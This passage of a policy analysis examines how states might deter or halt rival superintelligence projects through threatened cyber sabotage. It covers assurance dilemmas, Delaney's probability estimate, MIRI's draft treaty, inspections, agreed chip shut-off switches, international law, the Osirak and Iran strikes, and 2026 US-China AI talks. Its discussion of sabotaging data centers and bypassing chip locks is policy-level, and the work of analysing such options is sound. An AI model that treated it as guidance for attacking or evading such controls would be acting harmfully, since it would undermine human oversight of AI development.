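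The formula gives another reason why stopping a run is harder than preventing one. Before the run starts, the target can save the whole cost by giving in, but halfway through it can save only the half it hasn't spent. In the first row of the table, c falls to 0.5 and the net gain from finishing rises to 10.5, so the threshold rises from 0.91 to 0.95. When only a tenth of the cost remains, the threshold is 0.99. If a coercer spends months confirming what it has found, the target will therefore have less and less reason to stop.

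Private ownership makes a halt harder still. American companies decide for themselves when to train a model, so if their government does nothing, the training continues. Abecassis thinks officials might let them continue for fear that any intervention would spoil the country's chance of winning. To give in, the government would need the legal power to make several competing companies stop at once, because a company that stopped alone would fall behind its competitors at home and abroad.

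The gains and losses would also go to different people. Shareholders would collect much of the profit from a new model, while the general public would suffer most from an attack on the power grid. A company deciding on its own would therefore give P too little weight.

A coercer could try to frighten the companies directly. In a chapter of the Perry World House collection on the AGI race, Karl Mueller includes researchers and investors among the people an attacker might target. But the company's government would probably step in, as in the Sony case.

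### The assurance dilemma

Making a threat more frightening can also make it harder for the target to believe that it will be spared if it complies. Pauly calls this the assurance dilemma. A coercer that moves forces into place, or breaks into more of the target's networks, shows that it is serious about attacking, but also gives the target more reason to think that the attack will come whatever the target does.

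In the table, adding a punishment of 10 lowered the threshold from 0.91 to 0.48, but increasing the target's fear of complying by 5 raised it back to 0.71. If the new threats increased that fear by more than about 9, the coercer would have done better not to make them.

Libya, which pursued nuclear weapons from 1970 to 2003, is one of Pauly's main cases. *They Will Laugh at Us*, the chapter on Libya, disputes the popular account that the invasion of Iraq scared Muammar Qaddafi into giving up. It argues that American threats had been credible since 1986, when American aircraft bombed the country and hit one of his homes. Libya responded by hiding more of its nuclear work. Washington wanted to remove Qaddafi at that time, so giving up the program would not have saved him.

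By the late 1990s, the United States had dropped that goal, but it still had to convince Qaddafi. Libya's foreign minister recalled that after the attacks of September 11, 2001, President Bush sent word that Libya must get rid of its weapons or he would destroy them. Around the end of that year, Libya paid $100 million to $200 million for a complete uranium enrichment plant. When secret talks about the weapons began in 2003, Qaddafi suspected an ambush.

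The United States and Britain slowly overcame this suspicion. In 1998 they separated their demands, so that Libya could escape UN sanctions by handing over two suspects in the Lockerbie airliner bombing, while American sanctions remained tied to its weapons. In 2003 they kept the talks secret from hard-liners who might have wrecked them. They also showed Libya intelligence about its nuclear purchases, so a confession would reveal little that the two governments didn't already know. Libya agreed to disarm that December. Pauly rates the American threat as equally credible in March and December 2003, but considers the assurance much stronger in December.

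One case can't show that assurance mattered more than the threat, especially since Libya gave in when both were strong and few official records are available. But the case is good evidence that a coercer can't always succeed by threatening harder. After Libya gave in, American and British aircraft helped overthrow Qaddafi in 2011, and North Korean state media later cited Libya as a country that the United States had "coaxed" into disarming and then swallowed up by force.

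A state that gave up an AI project would have similar worries. China and the United States also quarrel over Taiwan, trade and chip exports, so either might expect the other to keep up the pressure for a different stated reason. Russia could sabotage the project even if Washington and Beijing had reached a deal. A coercer that shared its intelligence to reassure the target, as the United States and Britain did with Libya, might reveal which of the target's computers it had broken into.

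*The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, Pauly's concluding chapter, applies the idea to hacking. In May 2017 hackers linked to North Korea locked the files on 230,000 computers with a program called WannaCry and demanded $300 to $600 from each victim. After a week, only about 300 had paid. Some victims doubted that payment would get their files back, and they were right, since the hackers made little effort to restore them. (Others may simply have had backups.)

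Pauly also writes that the ideal threat loses its force once the target complies. A threat to sabotage a training run comes fairly close to this, because after the run stops there is nothing left to sabotage. But the target's banks could still be attacked after it complied. The punishment that would make MAIM's threats strong enough is therefore also the one that a target would find hardest to believe it could avoid by complying.

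Even if the coercer spared the target's computers, the target would still fear that the coercer would use the pause to get ahead. To relieve that fear, the coercer would have to limit its own AI program as well. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* argues that whether a target believes the coercer's assurances depends on the coercer's power and its reputation for restraint. If the coercer was ahead in AI and had just sabotaged its rival, both facts would make its assurances harder to believe.

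### Hardening, dispersal and restraint

The target can make sabotage less likely to succeed instead of giving in. Suppose better security cuts the chance that an attack works from 0.6 to 0.3. Then q falls from 0.34 to 0.17, and the average value of going ahead rises by about 1.8, before subtracting the cost of the security. The target should be willing to spend up to that much, which is nearly twice the cost of the run. This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that a threat can divert a lot of money from research, although the money also buys protection from the threat.

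Spreading the work over two sites could have a similar effect. If each site could finish the run alone, and an attack on either had an independent 0.6 chance of working, the chance of ruining both would be 0.36. The sites would need different software, suppliers and staff for the chances to be even roughly independent.

Mueller describes the disadvantages of defense. The target pays for most defenses in advance, whether or not an attack comes, and security measures can slow its own research. An attacker can also look for whatever the target has left unprotected. Poor odds don't deter an attacker when an attempt costs almost nothing, as is sometimes the case with hacking. He still thinks many forms of resilience are attractive, because backup equipment and spare capacity give a rival little reason to feel threatened.

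MAIM's supporters would disagree if the equipment protected a bid for superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which favors deterrence and cooperation over racing, also warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, a coercer could threaten them only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Strong cyber defenses might therefore expose a target to a worse form of attack.

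RAND's two resilience plans involve more than protecting data centers. Under Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy, published in April 2026, the United States would make its AI sector harder to disable and develop ways to counter new military capabilities that AI gives its adversaries. The strategy is meant neither to win the race nor to slow it down. A sturdier AI sector lowers q and makes sabotage a weaker threat. Only the better defenses against a rival's AI make stopping more attractive, because they lower A by making it less of a disaster to be overtaken.

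Mazarr calls his version Resilient Equilibrium. It includes the pledge not to preempt, protection of AI infrastructure, better intelligence on foreign AI programs, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and efforts to prepare the wider society for attacks and accidents involving AI. If both countries stayed roughly level, neither would have much reason to fear the other's next model. But both would keep building more capable AI, so the plan offers little to anyone who mainly worries that nobody can control superintelligence.

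### Delaney's one-in-four estimate

Oscar Delaney has put a number on how likely MAIM is to restrain a superintelligence project. In his essay for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the United States is ahead and China is the coercer. He breaks the argument into three claims:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. By this he means that the Communist Party would fall or China would cease to be a great power. He gives this about 70%.
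2. If so, China will attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months. He gives this about 60%.
3. If so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. He gives this about 60% as well.

Multiplying them gives

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

Delaney describes the resulting 25% as the chance that these dynamics slow AI development by at least six months, and perhaps by much longer. But by his own definitions, the first two claims already imply a six-month delay, and their probabilities multiply to 42%. The third claim adds that the United States gives in, so 25% is better understood as the chance that China's attacks cause a serious delay and the United States then gives in.

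That is different from the chance that a cyber threat would stop a training run. Delaney's second claim covers everything from hacking to assassinations, missiles and nuclear explosions high above the United States, so the figure for hacking alone should be lower. But a threat that worked without China ever having to attack would not satisfy that claim as he defines it, even though it would be MAIM's greatest success.

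He treats the three claims as largely independent, but they affect one another. For example, China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back. Multiplying is still correct if each percentage already assumes that the earlier claims are true, as his wording suggests. A harder problem is that all three percentages are his own judgments, not based on a record of similar cases. Lowering each by ten percentage points gives a result of 15%, and raising each by ten gives 39%.

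Readers who commented on the IAPS essay disagreed by more than that. One gave estimates of 90%, 95% and 70%, which multiply to about 60%, but was thinking mainly of hacking and other low-level sabotage, and was unsure that it would slow the United States much. Another thought 70% was far too high for the first claim. That reader expected China's leaders to find the idea of superintelligence outlandish, and thought their technology executives could always assure them that China was only slightly behind.

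## Sabotage as the penalty for breaking an AI treaty

A state that threatens sabotage without a treaty has to set the limit itself, detect violations by spying, and persuade a suspicious rival that it will be safe if it complies. An arms control treaty could help with all three, because both governments would accept the same limit and inspections before anyone started a forbidden training run. But a treaty needs a penalty for breaking it. Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary halt to AI development would fail because it lacks one. They argue that militaries want the very abilities a halt would forbid, and that "[w]ithout the threat of force, treaties will be reneged". Sabotage might therefore work better as the penalty in a treaty than as a threat on its own.

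### Proposals for enforcing a halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, made the best-known call for forcible enforcement in a short essay for TIME in March 2023. He wanted an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a forbidden cluster, the members should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He accepted that this might start a war, but he thought a war was less dangerous than a violation of the moratorium. He didn't explain who would decide that a data center was rogue, or on what evidence.

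Later proposals took the form of treaties. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafted a ban on building human-level AI until the international community was confident of controlling it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, went into much more detail about enforcement. In their draft, which they wrote at MIRI, the United States and China lead a coalition and are the first two members of its Executive Council. A technical body runs the inspections. As a last resort, any member may take "Protective Actions" against a state that is trying to build superintelligence, and the draft's examples include cyber operations to sabotage the work, seizure of chips and military strikes. (David Abecassis, who doubted that MAIM would deter anyone, is one of the draft's main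 authors.)

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI's research agenda (Barnett and Scher, 2025), describes a scenario between a bare threat and a treaty, which it calls "Threat of Sabotage". States keep AI weak by threatening to sabotage each other's projects, perhaps without any agreement, but they could make the arrangement more stable by agreeing to monitor each other or by dismantling some data centers. With enough such changes, it would become an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to halt dangerous AI work everywhere on request. In Barnett and Scher's judgment, the risk of war is high under Threat of Sabotage and low under an Off Switch followed by a halt. The lower rating assumes that the world manages to build the Off Switch.

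### Agreeing on the limit

The MIRI draft forbids training runs of more than 10^24 operations, one hundredth of the threshold in California's and New York's laws. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side can refuse. Any connected group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, has to move to a declared facility. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 operations, so a group just small enough to stay unmonitored would need about two years to reach 10^24.

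A limit like this is much clearer than "no intelligence recursion", and the target has agreed to it. It also binds the coercer, so a government that complies has less reason to fear that its rival will use the pause to overtake it. Once companies have stopped their existing runs, the treaty mostly requires that nobody start a new one, which is easier to enforce than an order to stop.

A fixed limit on computation goes out of date, though. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 operations could achieve in four years what takes about 8 × 10^25 today. The draft therefore also restricts research on better training methods and more efficient chips, although a few researchers with ordinary computers are much harder to monitor than a data center. MAIM has no obvious equivalent to these restrictions.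 *Against racing to AGI* points out that it is hard to see how sabotage would stop improvements in algorithms and hardware.

Changing the limit would also be politically difficult. The head of the technical body can lower it for 30 days in an emergency, but after that both the United States and China have to agree, so either could keep an outdated limit in force.

Some critics doubt that states should negotiate over any such number. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, while AI is a general-purpose technology (NIPP, 2026). It says states compete over chips, factories, talent and energy, which arms control was never designed to handle. This objection is strong against a treaty covering all military uses of AI, but weaker against a limit on large training runs, because those depend on chips that inspectors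 can count, at least for now.

### Inspections that also help an attacker

In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors had to visit the site, but they could also spy. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. *Proving the Negative* (2026), by Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, uses this episode to introduce three warnings for anyone designing limits on AI.

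His first warning comes from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who asked why arms control is so rare. A state needs enough access to check whether its rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses in the rival that the state could exploit in a war. If one side needs more access than the other can safely give, no deal is possible, even when both would prefer restraint.

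Nuclear power was fairly easy to inspect because a visitor to a reactor learns a lot about the reactor but little about the country's army. In their chapter of the Perry World House collection, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI is much harder, because civilian and military systems look almost the same and AI is used throughout both the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors would need deep access to tell forbidden work from permitted work, and that access would expose commercial and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" for arms control. They want the leading states and companies to form a kind of cartel, with common standards that make military AI systems recognizable, instead of trying to limit AI itself.

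Their argument is most convincing for finished AI systems. Checking a limit on training takes less information, because inspectors only have to establish roughly how much computing went into a model, not what the model can do. Daley notes that inspectors might still learn how quickly a country can assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites serve its military.

A state would reasonably want to admit fewer inspectors if the penalty for breaking the treaty were sabotage than if the worst penalty were a fine. An inspector who checks a data center will probably see its cooling plant, backup power and network layout, which are what a saboteur would most like to know about. Under the treaty, the inspector's own government may one day have to sabotage the site.

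Something like this happened in the 1990s, when a United Nations commission called UNSCOM was overseeing the destruction of Iraq's banned weapons. In December 1998, after Iraq obstructed the inspectors, American and British aircraft bombed the country for four days. American newspapers then reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraq's leadership. Iraq never let UNSCOM return, and UN weapons inspectors did not return for almost four years.

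Better technology alone doesn't remove the problem. Daley's second warning is that software able to find a forbidden run in a company's records can also reveal the company's schedule, and a rival can store the records and analyze them again later with better software. His third is that governments decide politically how much verification is enough, and someone who dislikes a treaty can treat any imaginable way of cheating as proof that it is unverifiable. The three problems make one another worse because fear of spying limits access, limited access leaves doubt, and opponents use the doubt to demand more access.

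Daley wants inspection systems that reveal only whether a state is complying, and that let the state check what the inspectors recorded. Cryptography can already do this for some narrow tasks, but nobody has shown that it would work for a whole treaty against a hostile government. The MIRI draft relies on simpler rules, such as forbidding inspectors to take data away. It also lets intelligence agencies and militaries negotiate lighter monitoring of their own data centers. That may be necessary to get them to agree, but it gives a cheating government an obvious place to hide a training run.

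The draft treaty relies mainly on spies and whistleblowers to find undeclared sites, and members would have to protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. Members would also promise not to hide their activities from one another's satellites and other surveillance. That promise would give a state threatening sabotage a new advantage, because a concealed cluster of 1,000 chips would breach the treaty whatever its owner was doing with it. Without a treaty, secrecy alone is weak evidence of a forbidden training run.

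### Finding a breach in time

Barnett and Scher think enforcement depends on a race against breakout time, which is how long a cheater needs to get from permitted AI to something dangerous. For a penalty to prevent that,

time to detect + time to establish a breach + time to respond < breakout time

Under the MIRI draft, an accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Executive Council then orders a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site, the state has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. If the Council takes a day to order the inspection, the inspectors need two days, and the Council needs one more to reach a finding, the whole procedure takes ten days.

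That is extremely fast for diplomacy, but some training runs could finish sooner. On the round figures used earlier, 10,000 chips could pass 10^24 operations in about 28 hours, before the accused state had to acknowledge the complaint. That breach would be less serious than it sounds, because many models trained with that much computation already exist. A run of 10^26 operations on the same chips would leave plenty of time to respond. With 100,000 chips it would take about twelve days, so a complaint on the first day would leave two days for a response. Daley makes a similar point about late detection. If the other treaty members discover a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model, they learn of it too late to prevent it.

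The larger problem is that the United States and China can each veto a challenge inspection of a suspected secret site on their own territory, because the Executive Council acts by consensus and they are its two initial members. Each could presumably also veto a finding that it had breached the treaty. The procedure could work well against a third country that worried both of them, but it would be much less useful against the two countries most able to build superintelligence.

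The draft gets around the veto by letting any member take Protective Actions on its own if it has credible evidence. The Council reviews the action afterward, but if the state that acted also has a veto, it could block a finding that it acted improperly. In a dispute between the two superpowers, the treaty therefore leaves them mostly where they would be without it, with one government assessing its own intelligence and deciding whether to attack.

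The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran used the veto differently. If one of the other parties complained of serious violations, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them off, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" procedure in August 2025, and the UN declared the sanctions back in force a month later. Russia and China opposed the move and rejected the result. Such a rule can therefore stop divided members from blocking a finding, but it can't make them carry out the penalty.

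### Choosing the penalty

Treaty members could start with milder penalties than sabotage. The MIRI draft mentions extra monitoring, surrender of chips, trade restrictions, frozen assets and visa bans. Daley suggests enhanced inspection or suspending access to each other's markets. The table compares the main choices when the violator is a powerful state.

| Penalty | How soon it slows a forbidden run | How easily members can reverse it | Main weakness |
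|---|---|---|---|
| Closer inspection | Within days, if the violator cooperates | Easily | The violator can refuse |
| Cutting off chip supplies | Months or years | Fairly easily | The violator already has chips and may make its own |
| Trade and financial sanctions | Months or years, if at all | Easily in law, often slowly in practice | Members hurt their own economies too |
| Agreed shut-off mechanism | Perhaps minutes | Easily, if its designers allow for it | The owner may have removed it |
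| Cyber sabotage | Hours to months, unpredictably | Poorly | The exploit may no longer work |
| Missile strike | At once, if it hits the right site | Not at all | War |

Cutting off chips suits this kind of violation better than general sanctions do, because it directly limits the next training run. It is also a natural penalty in a treaty that lets members keep their chips on condition that they submit to monitoring. But it can't stop a run that needs only the chips already installed. It is also less useful as an American threat against China, because the United States has already restricted sales of its best AI chips there since 2022. The United States might gain more by offering to relax those restrictions for as long as China complied.

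Sanctions work slowly and have a mixed record even when the demand is smaller. In an AI treaty, they might be mainly useful against a country that is still assembling a cluster. Only the measures in the last three rows of the table are fast enough to use against a training run that will finish in two weeks.

The formula from the previous section shows what a treaty could add to the threat of sabotage. In the example with a punishment of 10, a target that feared the result of complying would stop only if it put the chance of successful sabotage above 0.71. If a treaty removed the fear by binding the rival too, that threshold would fall to 0.48. Inspectors might raise the chance of detection from 0.8 to 0.95, and a formal finding might raise the chance of a response from 0.7 to 0.9. If sabotage still worked 60% of the time, the chance that all three happened would rise from 0.34 to

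0.95 × 0.9 × 0.6 ≈ 0.51

which is just enough to make the target stop.

However, cheating gains a state more when everyone else has stopped, because its lead will be bigger. If that raised the gain from 10 to 15, the threshold would go back up to 15/26, or 0.58, and sabotage would have to work about 68% of the time. A treaty can improve detection and make members more willing to respond, but it doesn't by itself make sabotage more likely to succeed. Members' exploits also keep expiring during years of compliance. Barnett and Scher ask whether states could keep sabotaging each other at all, since each side closes off the access the other has used.

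### Shut-off mechanisms agreed in advance

Members could avoid the problem of expiring exploits by building the means of sabotage into the data centers openly. Supporters of MAIM have raised the idea of joint off-switches, and Barnett and Scher ask what "the palatable and viable version" of putting bombs under each other's data centers would be. Scher and colleagues mention three possibilities, though their draft requires none of them:

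- Each side installs switches in the other's clusters and can permanently disable them.
- New chips contain a lock and stop working unless several states keep renewing their licenses.
- Members place important data centers in third countries, which could seize them if a member left the treaty.

Unlike an exploit, a switch works even though the target knows exactly where it is, so the two sides can test it together. Suppose a cheating owner has secretly disabled the switches on 20% of its racks. If inspectors choose 20 racks at random and turn them off, the chance that they find at least one bad switch is

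1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.99

If only 1% are disabled, the chance falls to 18%, but the cheater can then use only 1% of its racks to break the treaty. No coercer could safely test its exploits on the target's own equipment like this.

An agreed switch would also remove the need to leave AI projects vulnerable to sabotage. Barnett and Scher write that the Threat of Sabotage regime needs projects secure enough to keep out criminals and terrorists, but insecure enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage them. A weakness left open for one government may let in another. With a switch, the owner could protect everything else as well as it liked.

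It is hard to decide who should hold the key. If both superpowers have to turn it, the violator will refuse. But if either can turn it alone, China could shut down American data centers at the start of a war over Taiwan, and the United States could do the same to China. Hospitals and banks may depend on those data centers by then. Giving keys to three parties and requiring two of them to agree would lower both risks, but the superpowers would have to find a third party they both trusted. Anyone who stole a key or found a flaw in the lock could also do more damage than most acts of sabotage.

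The owner also physically holds the equipment and may be able to remove or bypass a switch. Expiring licenses are harder to defeat by cutting a cable, because a chip stops working if its license isn't renewed. As with the snapback rule, the penalty takes effect unless the members agree to prevent it. But any member could then punish the others over an unrelated dispute by withholding its approval. Scher and colleagues think current technology for controlling chips remotely probably has security flaws that would let owners get around it, so inspectors would still have to visit. None of these measures helps with old chips that have no lock or with undeclared chips.

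Kill switches in chips are a sensitive subject for China's government. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had any and publicly argued against building kill switches into them. A switch that both sides held would be fairer than the one-sided kind Beijing feared, but officials would still have to trust that the chip had no hidden ones.

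An agreed shut-off would work best at declared sites, where inspectors are already present. Outsiders would know least about secret sites, and enforcement there would still depend on exploits or missiles.

### Ending the penalty

The MIRI draft requires a state that takes a Protective Action to publish a statement as soon as security permits. The statement must explain the action's purpose, identify what the state is attacking, and commit the state to stopping once the target meets specified conditions. Members may not use a Protective Action to overthrow a government or seize territory. A penalty with these rules gives the target a better reason to comply than an anonymous attack does.

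The target still has to believe that the sabotage will end if it complies. If the coalition must certify that the forbidden work has stopped, the state that attacked may be able to veto the certificate. Sabotage is also hard to reverse. Members can lift sanctions on a particular day or turn a reversible switch back on, but a data center's owner can't be sure that hackers have removed everything they left behind. The hackers may want to leave some of it in place in case they need it again.

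The target also can't easily prove that it has given up its models. It can hand over chips and let inspectors watch it dismantle a building, but someone may have copied a model. Barnett and Scher think states might have to delete AI systems capable of automating research, and admit that this would be difficult to verify. A coercer that doubts the deletion has a reason to continue the penalty, in which case a target that did delete everything gets nothing for complying.

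The draft is also meant to prevent retaliation, by having members agree in advance that a measured Protective Action isn't an act of aggression. This could help a government that wanted a reason not to retaliate. But a state that has already broken the ban on training may break the ban on retaliating too, and the treaty gives the other members no new power to stop a nuclear-armed state from doing so.

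### What international law allows

The UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another, except in self-defense or with the Security Council's authorization. Many governments and lawyers judge a cyberattack by its effects, so using one to wreck a cooling plant would probably count as force if bombing the plant would. Corrupting a model without breaking anything is less clearly a use of force, but it might still violate the target's sovereignty.

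Self-defense is a doubtful justification for sabotage. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers extend this right to imminent attacks, but training a model isn't an armed attack, and the danger may be years away. In a footnote in the Perry World House collection, Karl Mueller notes that preemptive war may be legal but preventive war usually isn't. The MIRI draft cites Article 51 and argues that the speed and scale of the threat may require acting early. The treaty's members could agree to read the law that way, but other states and courts needn't accept that reading.

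A treaty makes more difference to milder responses. When one state breaks its obligations to another, the injured state may take countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be illegal. They must be proportionate and aimed at restoring compliance, should be reversible where possible, and can't involve force. Training a large model breaks no international obligation today, so sabotaging it can't be justified as a countermeasure. If a treaty banned such training, temporarily disabling a forbidden run could be lawful as long as it didn't amount to force.

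If a state has agreed in advance that others may switch off its chips after a breach, doing so carries out the agreement. Advance consent is a much more doubtful legal basis for an airstrike, partly because the government might withdraw it before the planes arrived, and because the UN Charter overrides conflicting treaties. The MIRI draft also allows action against former members and against countries that never joined, even though the latter never consented. Such action would need a Security Council resolution or a very broad view of self-defense. The United States and China couldn't guarantee a resolution even if they agreed, since Russia, Britain and France also have vetoes.

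### Osirak and Iran

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it started operating. Israel believed Iraq would use it to make nuclear weapons. Iraq was a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had found no breach. The IAEA's director said Israel had attacked the agency's inspection system as well as the reactor. The UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike.

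Iraq never rebuilt the reactor, so the attack stopped that route to a bomb. But Saddam Hussein responded by starting a much larger secret program to enrich uranium. By one common estimate, the number of people working on nuclear weapons grew from about 400 to 7,000. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed former Iraqi scientists, concluded that the attack turned a hesitant program into a determined one. Others think Iraq would have had a bomb sooner with the reactor, and there is no way to test either view. Iraq kept admitting IAEA inspectors to its declared buildings while doing secret work in others at the same site. Outsiders learned the full extent of the program only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War.

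Iran is a better test because an international body found it in violation before other states attacked it. The 2015 agreement limited Iran's uranium enrichment and let inspectors monitor it closely. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions, although inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. Iran began exceeding the limits the next year. On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board declared that Iran had broken its inspection obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States joined nine days later.

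The board's vote didn't authorize an attack, and American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet that week. The formal finding therefore gave the attackers some legitimacy but gave no one else a say in the response. The Pentagon estimated that the strikes had set the program back one to two years, though early American intelligence reportedly put the delay at only months.

The strikes damaged Iran's nuclear equipment, but they also immediately disrupted inspections. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA at the beginning of July, and the agency withdrew its remaining inspectors. Before the attack, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short step from weapons grade. Some inspectors returned later in the summer, but not to the bombed sites, and the agency could no longer verify where the uranium was.

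The same could happen with AI. A saboteur who destroys a cooling plant leaves the checkpoints intact, and a checkpoint is easier to move than 440 kilograms of uranium. The sabotage would delay that training run, but if the violator then expelled the inspectors, the coalition would know less about the next one.

The dispute also outlasted the delay. On February 28, 2026, about eight months after the first attacks, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran again, in a war whose aims went well beyond the nuclear program. On the first day, a Tomahawk missile destroyed an elementary school in the town of Minab. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) reports that Iranian authorities recorded 168 dead, more than 110 of them children, and that the likely cause was a targeting failure. The MIRI draft tells members to minimize harm to civilians,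 but that rule can't ensure that they choose the right targets.

Iraq and Iran were both much weaker than the states that attacked them, and neither had a nuclear weapon. The coalition enforcing an AI treaty could attack a similar country in much the same way, but neither case is evidence that it could do so to China or the United States.

### Where US-China talks stood in late 2026

The United States and China resumed talking about AI risks in 2026, and agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to hold a new round of talks. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials argued in July that the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Their argument was meant to reassure Americans, but Chinese officials might read it as a reason to disclose less.

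Xi Jinping visited Washington in September. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. The name is misleading, because *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that President Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for all AI. The Chinese statement called the same talks an AI dialogue. Both governments also promised a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The summit ended without a formal agreement on AI, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) pointed out in *Before the first AI crisis*.

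By November the plans were slightly more specific. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the two countries would hold the dialogue in Shenzhen, share methods of testing AI and create a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that they would go on competing but had to work together to reduce risks and avoid misunderstandings.

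An alert channel could be useful long before any treaty. A government whose training cluster failed mysteriously could ask its rival about it, and a saboteur could explain privately what it wanted. But either side could also lie through the channel, and each side has to decide that an incident is worth reporting.

Shared testing methods could also help lead to an AI treaty. Daley notes that an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear explosions, and that negotiators later built their work into the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. He thinks AI would need a much faster process, in which experts repeatedly test monitoring systems to see what they detect and what information they leak. He also warns that a state that expects a lasting advantage from being first has little reason to accept monitoring that would warn its rivals.

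After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement concerns how armed forces use AI, and neither government announced a limit on training, a right to inspect data centers or a penalty for violations.
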